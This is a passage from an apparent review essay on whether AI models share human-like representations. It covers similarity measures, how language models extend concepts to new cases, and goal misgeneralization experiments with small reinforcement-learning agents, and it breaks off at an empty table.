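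In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues challenged the evidence because similarity scores can rise with model size even if the models have no more structure in common. To correct for this, they estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling the items, so that one model's dog might be compared with another's car. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the results, the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared after the correction. Larger models' nearest neighbours still matched more often, but their distances did not match more closely. For example, two models could both place the cat nearest to the dog, while one places the car twice as far from the dog as the cat is and the other places it ten times as far.

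Agreeing about which items are neighbours is a much weaker condition than sharing a representation. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible criteria from weak to strong. The hypothesis requires the strongest, but its evidence meets only one near the weak end. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise argues that the evidence is compatible with a more modest claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Those structures need not be human ones. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues studied also learned features similar to one another's, but people could not see them.

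### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Linear probing raises agreement with people, but it may do so by changing the network's representation so much that we learn little about the original. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with simulated data, where they knew which model had generated the choices. They first fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million THINGS judgments and adjusted each one's T so that its choices varied as much as people's do. They then used one model to generate artificial odd-one-out choices, fitted all twenty models to these choices from scratch, and checked whether the model that had generated them best predicted new ones.

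The method identified the model that had generated the data less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than 50% with 100,000, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The method often picked one version of CLIP when another model had generated the data. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible fitting made the models easier to tell apart but worsened their predictions of human choices.

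This weakens the case for ranking models by their scores after probing. Muttenthaler and colleagues' finding that data and objective matter more than size is less affected, because they also saw it in the unadjusted similarities. A fitted model can still be useful for forecasting people's choices, whether or not it works as people do. But Avitan and Golan tested new images of the same kind as those used for fitting, and they suggest that OOD images might distinguish the models better. Models that score nearly the same on familiar kinds of images could therefore still differ on unfamiliar kinds.

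### Comparing only what matters for the decision

An overall similarity score includes many features that don't affect a particular decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) tried to leave these out in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*. For a choice between cats and dogs, they find the direction in a network's embeddings, or in recordings of brain cells, that best separates the two classes. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which is high for images that look strongly like a cat and low for those that look strongly like a dog. They then correlate two observers' decision variables within each class. The correlation is high if the cats that look most like dogs to one observer also look most like dogs to the other. Unlike error consistency, this measure uses how close each decision was as well as whether it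 was right.

Noise in brain recordings would make this correlation too low. To correct for it, the researchers split each observer's cells or network units into halves and divide the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer.

The correlation between two macaque monkeys was 0.57, while the average correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet was 0.29. More accurate networks were less like the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and similarity to the monkeys. Neither adversarial training nor larger training sets made networks more like the monkeys, though adversarial training made them more like one another. The study used only two monkeys and recorded about 100 cells in each. The monkeys were also just looking at the pictures, so the researchers had to assume how a brain would use the recorded activity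 to make decisions.

Other measures give different results for accurate networks. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, used regression to predict human fMRI recordings, and networks with better ImageNet performance gave better predictions. Across these studies, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were more similar to human brain activity, less similar to monkeys' decision variables, and almost no different in their agreement with human odd-one-out choices. The studies also differ in species and networks, so the choice of measure may not explain all of the disagreement. But anyone claiming that better networks are more or less human-like has to specify which kind of similarity they mean.

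### Does alignment predict generalization?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start from a teacher who describes a new object to a student by comparing it with familiar ones, for example "closer to the dog than to the car". Suppose the student's own representation disagrees with a fraction ε of such statements. Information theory gives the useful information in each one:

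C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The student needs about 1/C times as many statements as a perfectly aligned student, which is 1.9 times as many if ε is 0.1 and 8.4 times if ε is 0.3. At 0.5, the statements carry no information. At 0.9, the student again needs 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows that most statements are reversed can reverse them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the worst learning at medium alignment.

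Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision models, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgments, and found the predicted curve when the models had to learn new categories from a few examples. The most aligned models did far better than the rest. These models were also better at recognizing unusual renderings, such as sketches and paintings, and at recognizing photographs chosen because they fool most networks. Both advantages remained after the researchers corrected for ordinary ImageNet accuracy. They conclude that alignment is often sufficient for good generalization but not necessary.

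The part of the theory about low alignment is harder to apply to real models because it requires a student that disagrees with people more often than chance. A model that simply organizes images in its own way would disagree only about half the time, so the good performance of the least aligned models may have another cause.

Yu and colleagues also report that alignment and generalization go together, and link both to local intrinsic dimension. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood. They estimate it from how quickly the distance grows from an item to its successive neighbours:

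dimension ≈ 1 / average of ln(T_K / T_j)

T_j is the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour, and the average runs over all neighbours closer than the K-th. Networks with a lower local dimension were more like one another, predicted brain activity better and scored higher on ImageNet. However, the study measured generalization by ImageNet performance, so the result provides little evidence about OOD images.

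AligNet provides stronger evidence because it changed the representations instead of comparing different models. With one labelled example per category, the adjusted models did better than the originals in 32 of 40 comparisons. They also did better when the test images came from different subgroups of a category than the training images, and their accuracy on photographs that fool most networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of the gain could come from the general image knowledge of the teacher, a large pretrained model. Still, the results suggest that a more human-like organization can improve accuracy out of distribution.

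### Learning human values from a few examples

In AI safety, the question is whether human-like representations would also help a system learn what people value. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives an example in which a person scolds a robot for stealing candy and wants it to avoid similar wrongs before it has tried them. Which actions the robot avoids depends on which ones it represents as similar to stealing candy.

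Their theory uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of a new action from the values of known ones:

predicted values = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y holds the known values, K the similarities among known actions, and K* the similarities between known and new actions. With a single known action that has a similarity of 1 to itself, the prediction is that action's value times its similarity to the new action. As an invented example, suppose stealing candy has a value of −10. If the robot's similarity between stealing candy and stealing a bicycle is 0.8, it predicts −8 for stealing the bicycle. If the similarity is 0.2, it predicts only −2, which a small expected benefit could outweigh.

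In the experiments, a learning agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions drawn at random from a set of 50 that people had rated, and received a noisy reward based on the ratings. The agent's measure of how similar the actions were came from a language model and stayed fixed. Agents with more human-like similarity measures learned faster, took fewer bad actions (those rated below 50) while learning, and did better on actions they had not tried. These results held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

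Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning values, and their formula shows why it cannot be sufficient. Reversing every reward, from y to −y, changes the sign of every prediction, so an agent with the same human-like similarities learns to prefer theft exactly as fast as it would have learned to avoid it. The experiments also based rewards directly on people's ratings, so they did not test what an agent learns when its reward fits both the intended goal and an unintended one.

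### Similar geometry, different behaviour

A network uses a further step, such as its final layer, to turn its representation into an output. Suppose this step is a linear classifier that answers "yes" if its score is above zero. If none of the embeddings for the dog, the cat and the car is a weighted sum of the other two, the classifier can produce any of the eight possible patterns of yes and no, depending on its weights. Two networks with identical similarity tables could therefore give opposite answers for all three. Klabunde and colleagues found a milder version of this in robust networks, where the conflicting labels came largely from the final layer.

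The similarities still affect which pattern a network learns from limited data. If it is trained only on the dog, it will probably give the same answer for the cat, but it may not for the car. This is an inductive bias, but further training can override it, for example by rewarding "yes" for dogs and "no" for cats.

A similarity table also covers only the items researchers chose to compare. A network could match people on every pair of ordinary photographs and still respond differently to an adversarial example or a scene unlike any in the set. Even full agreement about the relevant items may not show which goal a network has learned. The delivery robot could represent colours, doors and recipients just as people do and still learn to go to blue doors.

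## How language models extend concepts to new cases

A model that represents two items similarly will probably treat them alike, but not always. Researchers can test this more directly by giving the model new information about one item and seeing which other items it applies the information to. They can also ask it whether an unfamiliar thing belongs to a familiar category. Both methods test concept extension, the judgment of which new cases fall under a known concept or share a newly learned property. Psychologists have given people such tests since the 1970s, and many of the tests use only words, so researchers can ask language models nearly the same questions.

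### From robins to sparrows

In a property induction task, people learn that one or more categories have some property and judge whether another category has it too. People who hear that robins have sesamoid bones are much more likely to believe that sparrows have them than that whales do. Researchers choose an unfamiliar property so that people have to rely on how the animals are related instead of what they know about bones.

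In 1990, Osherson and colleagues catalogued the main patterns in people's answers and proposed the similarity-coverage model to explain them:

strength = α × (similarity of the new case to the closest known case) + (1 − α) × coverage

Coverage is the average similarity between each member of a category and the known case closest to it. The category is the smallest one that includes every animal mentioned. The weight α is between 0 and 1. If the conclusion is about a whole category, such as all mammals, the strength equals the coverage.

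In an example with invented numbers, the only mammals are cats, lions, giraffes and mice, and a cat's similarity is 0.8 to a lion, 0.3 to a giraffe and 0.4 to a mouse. If cats have the property, coverage is (1 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4, or about 0.63. With α at 0.5, the argument that lions also have the property has a strength of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for giraffes. If lions and giraffes have a similarity of 0.4, and mice are more similar to cats than to either, cats and giraffes together support a conclusion about all mammals with a strength of 0.80. Cats and lions support it with a strength of only 0.70, because they are less varied and cover the category less well.

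More evidence can also weaken an argument, a pattern called non-monotonicity. For example, people are more convinced that bees have a property when told only that flies have it than when told that both flies and orangutans have it. Adding orangutans widens the smallest category that includes all the animals mentioned from insects to animals in general, and flies and orangutans cover that broader category poorly. People may also assume that whoever chose the evidence was trying to help, and a helpful person would not mention orangutans to support a claim about insects.

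In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) tested eleven of these patterns on 110 people and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models. People and models chose the stronger argument in each of 792 pairs about mammals, birds or vehicles. Testing each pattern in all three domains gave 33 tests. People significantly favoured the predicted argument in 20 of them, GPT-4 in 19 and GPT-3.5 in 2. GPT-4 matched people in 15 of their 20. These counts are only a rough guide, because people gave about nine judgments on each pair and GPT-4 gave one, so the tests could detect weaker preferences in people than in GPT-4.

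GPT-4's clearest failure was in not reproducing non-monotonicity, the effect in which adding evidence weakens an argument. When the conclusion was about a specific category, such as bees, it favoured the argument with the extra evidence in all three domains. Its written reasoning often relied on the assumption that another example must strengthen a conclusion. It preferred varied evidence for conclusions about all mammals and all birds, as Osherson and colleagues' theory predicts, although the people in this experiment did not.

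In a second experiment, 610 people rated arguments one at a time. When the conclusion was about a specific category, GPT-4's ratings followed people's nearly as well as a similarity-coverage model built on human similarity ratings did. But when the argument generalized from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings did not correlate with people's. Its ratings of how similar mammals are to each other correlated with people's at more than 0.6, so fairly human-like similarity judgments did not ensure that it extended properties as people do. Han and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go far beyond the stated facts.

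### A hidden taxonomy of invented words

A model that extends a property from robins to sparrows may just have read many similar sentences about both birds. To avoid this problem, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) invented both the entities and the properties in *Latent Taxonomies*. They placed eight entities at the ends of a tree that branches in two at each of three levels. Pairs on the same final branch shared six properties, pairs that had only the branch above in common shared four, and all other pairs shared two.

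The training text stated these properties one at a time in ordinary sentences and never mentioned a category. One entity also had an extra property. For example, the text might include "bisder chubbles bragely" but nothing about whether ruper, the entity on the same branch, does too. Each of the six entities on other branches had an extra property of its own. A model could fit this text by memorizing each sentence on its own or by grouping entities that share many properties, so its answer about ruper depends on its inductive bias.

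The researchers measured how much more readily a model gave ruper the extra property of its neighbour than those of more distant entities:

induction advantage = log p(neighbour's property | ruper) − average of log p(distant entity's property | ruper)

If a model gives the neighbour's property a probability of 2% and each of the others 0.5%, the advantage is ln 4, or about 1.4.

The researchers mixed these invented sentences into the continued pre-training of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the text. The models came to favour the neighbour's property, and the similarities between their internal representations matched the tree. When the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, the preference disappeared, so it must have come from the pattern of shared properties.

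Models showed a stronger preference after a larger amount of ordinary pre-training. Larger models showed a weaker preference when the amount of text stayed fixed. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize individual sentences so quickly that they have less need to group the entities. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorize faster and generalize less, which fits this explanation but does not establish it. Developers usually train larger models on more data, but this experiment did not vary size and data together.

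The effects of this training were easy to undo. The preference faded within a few hundred training steps once the invented sentences stopped. When a second round of training regrouped the same entities, the models lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models with no earlier grouping did. After enough examples of a different grouping in a prompt, the models followed the prompt instead of their training, so someone who knew only the training taxonomy would have predicted the wrong answer.

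The experiment shows that predicting the next word can be enough to produce the basic human pattern. It does not show how closely the models matched people, because nobody gave people the same task. Unlike the categories in this tree, real concepts also overlap and have exceptions, and the best grouping depends on the property. For example, a fact about how dolphins breathe should carry over to cows, but a fact about how they swim should not.

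### When a feature should not carry over

People expect aeroplanes to be fast, and they expect the same of red aeroplanes but not of ones with broken engines. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested whether language models adjust their expectations in this way, using 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as lemons and yellow. Fifty of the pairs were stereotypes about nationality or gender, where extending a feature too readily could do harm.

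For each opening, such as "Red airplanes are", they compared the log-probability of the feature with that of the model's most likely next word. A flexible model should find "fast" most likely after the first of these openings and least likely after the last:

strong engines > plain aeroplanes ≥ red aeroplanes > broken engines > slow aeroplanes

The tests covered ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion. The smallest model rated the feature more likely after an opening like "strong engines" than after the plain opening for 81.9% of pairs. The largest did so for 49.7%, about chance. Models of every size were also close to chance at rating the feature more likely after an irrelevant detail, such as redness, than after a damaging one, such as a broken engine.

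Larger models did better on one comparison. The plain opening scored about as high as, or higher than, the opening with an irrelevant detail in 71.4% of pairs for the smallest model and 95.5% for two of the larger ones. However, this is a poor test of whether models extend the feature, because a model could pass by memorizing "airplanes are fast" without ever applying it to red airplanes. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models were memorizing the plain statement.

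The results for the last two openings are harder to interpret. Models gave "fast" a higher probability after "broken engines" than after "slow airplanes" in only 10% to 24% of pairs, well below chance. This may be partly because opposites often appear near each other in text, so "slow" makes "fast" more likely whatever the sentence means. The researchers also based the expected order on their theory, not on people's answers to the same openings.

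In a further experiment, they trained small models from scratch on children's stories that mentioned two invented categories, one of them fast and the other poor. Some versions of the text just repeated the link between category and feature. With these versions, adding an irrelevant detail to a plain opening did not make the feature more likely in 90% of checks, but adding a strengthening detail made it more likely in only 3%. When the text instead explained how circumstances affected the feature, these figures were 35% and 62%. A mixture of all kinds of text gave the best overall pass rate, 51%, only slightly above the 47% for repetition. How the training text presents a fact can therefore affect how a model extends it, as well as whether the model can recall it.

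### Whether a fake watch is a watch

Adjectives can change whether something belongs to a category. Most people say that a fake watch is still a watch, but they don't accept a counterfeit dollar bill as a dollar bill. People can't judge such cases from the adjective alone. They also have to know which properties a watch must have and which ones watches only tend to have.

*Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (Ross, Davidson and Kim, 2024) compared language models with people on 798 adjective-noun pairs. Of these, 180 did not appear in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. People had rated each pair on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The models, all now old, included several versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.

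In one experiment, models and people read short stories that determined whether, for instance, a fake crowd was still a crowd. It still is if it is made up of paid actors, but much less so if it is made up of painted dummies. The best models chose the intended answer about as often as people did, and nearly all the models did as well on new adjective-noun pairs as on common ones. Only six of the 28 pairs were new, but a test of all 798 pairs without stories gave a similar result. Llama 3 70B matched people's ratings equally well for common and rare pairs, so it was probably not just recalling answers from its training text.

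Without a story, people often disagree, so the researchers compared the whole spread of answers. They took a model's probability for each of the five answers, q, and the share of people who gave that answer, p, and calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The divergence between people's answers and a model's is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. If people split evenly between "definitely yes" and "definitely not" and a model puts all its probability on "definitely yes", the divergence is about 0.31. Ross and colleagues counted anything up to 0.25 as reasonably human-like. By that standard, Llama 3 70B, the closest model overall, matched people on 75.3% of pairs.

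Much of that success came from easy pairs such as "multicolored flower". The model's average divergence was 0.08 for adjectives that usually leave the category intact, but 0.26 for adjectives such as "fake" and "counterfeit". Giving all five answers equal probability would have done better, at 0.20. The model also did badly when an ordinary adjective had an unusual effect. For whether a homemade cat is a cat, it put nearly all its probability on "definitely yes", while people's ratings ranged from "definitely not" to "probably yes", presumably because many imagined a toy.

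Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a single model's probabilities need not match the spread of opinion in a population, so they also had Llama 3 70B write twelve stories about each pair and answer the question for each story. For "homemade cat", it wrote about knitted and cardboard cats, and its divergence fell from 1.00 to 0.33. But the method was worse overall, matching people on only 61.4% of all pairs.

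Word probabilities may also understate how well a model separates categories. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how models distinguish probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. The researchers paired sentences from two categories, subtracted the model's internal state for one from its state for the other, and averaged the differences across pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting direction sorted new sentences at least as well as the sentences' probabilities did, and sometimes much better. People also tended to disagree about the sentences that fell between categories inside the models. A model could therefore represent some of the human uncertainty about homemade cats even if its answer probabilities don't show it.

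### Typical members and invented ones

Like people, GPT-4 tended to generalize more readily from typical members of a category, such as robins, than from unusual ones, such as penguins, in all three domains that Han and colleagues studied. But the input embeddings that Shani and colleagues studied mostly correlated only weakly with human typicality ratings.

The measurement method probably explains part of this difference. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.64, while tests of other models on sentences such as "football is a sport" gave correlations of 0.24 to 0.41. A model can thus give fairly human-like ratings when asked, even if typicality has little effect on its word probabilities or embeddings.

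Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 people to list, in Italian, narrower categories of 187 everyday things, such as kinds of dog or hammer, and gave several models the same task. They found low agreement between the models and people, though it varied a lot by topic. Both people and models had the least trouble with food and the most with plants.

Some of the models' answers named kinds of things that don't seem to exist. Llama 3.1 70B did best by this measure, with 82% of its answers appearing at least once in a large collection of Italian web text. Many of the rest overextended a naming pattern. For example, the model produced a thirteen-armed candelabrum, based on the real "five-armed candelabrum", and a "white Scotch fir", based on real names of firs. Some missing phrases may name things that are real but rare, so 82% could underestimate the share of answers that name real things. Still,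 these mistakes show that a model can extend a naming pattern to things that don't exist.

### Correct answers from unintended rules

Tests with words can show whether a model gives the same answer as people, but usually not why. Researchers can learn more by having the model state the rule it used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid.

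A few examples usually fit more than one rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the middle colour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least common numbers and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

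OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, while people who saw them as images solved 73.0%. The researchers then judged whether each stated rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong. For this comparison, the models could write and run code, which slightly lowered their scores on the number grids. The table of results lists people's figures in the image columns because they never saw the numbers.

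| Solver | Solved, numbers | Solved with an unintended or wrong rule, numbers | Solved, images | Solved with an unintended or wrong rule, images | Stated the intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27% of correct answers | 29.2% | not given | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27% of correct answers | 5.8% | not given | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 19% of correct answers | 6.9% | not given | 14.4% |
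| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | 7% of correct answers | not comparable |

On number grids, the models therefore looked more human-like when judged by their accuracy than by the rules they stated, but the reverse was true with images. There, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid, partly because they had trouble reading a grid's size from a picture. Without code, o3 solved only 5.6% of the image puzzles.

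The difference between how often models and people give unintended or wrong rules is less certain than the table suggests. About 19% of people's correct answers came with a rule that the researchers could not classify. If all those rules were unintended or wrong, the share of people's correct answers with such rules would be 26%, close to o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%. People also had no colour numbers to build a rule from, and nobody has tested whether they would use such shortcuts if they had the numbers.

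A model may also state a rule it did not use. Beger and colleagues found that the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, which makes the rules useful evidence. However, they also ran each model three times on 48 puzzles. Its stated rule fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of the puzzles they could compare, so an observer who had seen the rule from one run could not be confident about the next.

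The same doubt applies to ARC-AGI-1, a better-known set of similar but harder puzzles. An early version of o3 solved 76% of one test set at its low-effort setting and 88% at its high-effort setting. People averaged 64% on a different set, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Beger and colleagues point out that nearly all such results are based only on whether the grids are correct, not on the rules used to produce them. A perfect score would rule out shortcuts that fail on the test puzzles, like Gemini's, but a model could still earn one with shortcuts that give the right answers, like Claude's. To tell such a shortcut from the intended rule, researchers need new puzzles on which the two give different answers.

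### What models may have read

Language models learn from human-written text, including descriptions of how people judge things. That text probably includes statements that robins are typical birds, arguments about whether fake things are real, and perhaps the psychology papers that introduced these tests. A model could therefore give human-like answers because it has learned what people say about such cases, even if it would extend concepts quite differently from people when its training text doesn't describe them.

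Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed a preference for varied evidence in an experiment where the human participants did not. This preference is well known in psychology, so GPT-4 could have picked it up from published accounts. It could also have reasoned that varied evidence is better. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

New combinations of words only reduce the problem, because a pair missing from C4 may still resemble many pairs that people have discussed. Sobotka and colleagues used invented words, which makes it very unlikely that the answers were in a model's training data. But the models that generalized best had also been trained on the most ordinary text beforehand, and they could have learned from it that things with many properties in common tend to share others. A stricter test would teach people and models the same invented concepts and compare their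 answers on cases that nobody has written about.

How well we can predict a model's answers depends partly on why they resemble people's. If they are human-like because the model learned from descriptions of human judgments, they may stop being human-like in cases those descriptions don't cover. This is especially hard to check for concepts such as harm and fairness, because people have written so much about them. A model could give the usual verdicts on familiar cases of harm but fail to change its answer when the circumstances change. Models in Mun and colleagues' tests often failed in this way with broken engines.

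## Learned goals in small reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers can identify a trained agent's learned goal in the same way that they test which of two rules a model follows, by choosing a case where the two give different answers. They put the agent (a system that acts to earn reward) in a situation where two candidate goals require different actions, and see which goal it pursues. For the delivery robot, that could be a street where the recipient's door is red and a neighbour's is blue. One trial isn't enough, because the robot may go to whichever door is nearer. The robot also has to keep driving competently, because a crash wouldn't show which goal it was pursuing.

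Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a calculation. It compares two explanations of a path the agent took:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule)

One test for goal misgeneralization compares how probable a system's behaviour would be if it were an "agent", which moves towards some goal, or a "device", which follows a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization if it is more probable under the agent explanation but earns low reward. In a small grid world, paths that led to the goal's old location were millions of times more probable under the agent explanation. Paths that wandered at random were more than ten times as probable under the device explanation. This comparison becomes impractical to calculate in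 larger worlds, so most experiments count how often the agent makes each choice.

### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents were convolutional networks that received only screen pixels as input. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which were too varied for them to succeed by memorizing a route.

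The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels made this mistake much less often.

Going to the end of the level fits at least two goals: reaching the wall and moving right. To tell them apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

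Another part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. Training uses those estimates to improve the agent's choice of actions. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who had examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a failure that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, and it trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

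Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their account of goal misgeneralization does not predict which of the possible goals training will produce.

### A preference for colour that was really about channels

Langosco and colleagues also ran a test much like the experiments on texture and shape in image classifiers. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

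Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the lines disappear about half of the time and the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, simplified the mazes and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

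Their explanation starts from the fact that computers store images as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red grid or the green one. In the green grid, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, while a red line on a black background does not appear at all. An agent that relies on the green grid should therefore choose a green line over a yellow gem, and a yellow gem over a red line.

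The grid an agent relied on depended on the random seed. With black backgrounds, among agents whose training differed only in the seed, about as many preferred a green line as a red one, though many had no strong preference. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the grids explain much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

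A few agents behaved unlike the rest. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. A developer who had trained only that agent would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training method.

### Testing every pair of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically varied the training history of their agents, which were small convolutional networks with 4.8 million weights. The agents learned to reach an object in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The object was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step.

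Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one goal each for 3 million steps. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue here because they expected it to behave like red. This gave 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 including the original twelve.

To measure what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), which made 24 objects and 276 pairs. They tested each agent on every pair in 100 mazes.

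Nothing in training required these choices to form a pattern. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young tested for a consistent order by giving each object a score, separately for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

If an agent chooses A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, each at odds of 3 to 1, the scores predict that it will choose A over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.7% of held-out pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

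The agents' preferences out of distribution were therefore mostly coherent, but this does not mean that the agents had human concepts. An agent that went towards whichever object had more red pixels would also have consistent scores.

The scores are also averages over mazes, so they could hide ways in which the agent's behaviour depends on the layout. Langosco and colleagues had trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and reported that it went to the corner when they moved the cheese. In a later statistical analysis of such an agent, Peli found strong evidence that two properties of the maze affected whether it went to the cheese or the corner. "It wants to reach the corner" is therefore only a summary of the agent's behaviour.

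### What the agents preferred

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with lines and gems. Brown and Young link this to earlier evidence that convolutional networks favour shape over colour. But the result also depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were black too.

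Goals from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, a feature scored much higher in agents whose first goal had included it than in those whose first goal had not. This is less surprising because the second stage contained no blue diamonds, so training could not penalize the old preference. The result therefore does not show that such preferences would survive an attempt to remove them.

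When the two goals shared a feature, the order of training affected what the agent valued. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. It could already succeed in the second stage by going to red objects, so it had little need to learn about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had no feature in common.

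### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to forecast an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network with ten hidden numbers and simulates how training would change them. From these numbers it calculates a value for each of the ten features (four colours and six shapes), and an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The forecast for a maze with objects A and B is

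P(A first) = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither object. For training on a single object, the simulation adjusts the hidden numbers step by step to increase

p + τ × [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

Here p = e^v/(e^v + 1) is the chance of reaching the goal when it is the only object. The second part, weighted by τ, rewards unpredictability and keeps p below 100%. The slope of this expression is zero when v = 1/τ, so training stops there. The fitted τ was about 0.70, which gives v = 1.43 and p = 81%.

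Training on one goal also changes the value of other objects:

change in value = (1/τ − v) × s(object, goal) / s(goal, goal)

In this formula, v is the goal's value before the stage begins, and s is a fitted measure of how similarly the network treats two objects. The first factor is how much the agent still has to learn, which is small if the agent already values the goal.

An example with invented numbers shows how this produces the effects of training history. The example assumes that all values start at 0, training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.5, crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds, and features don't affect one another.

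| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
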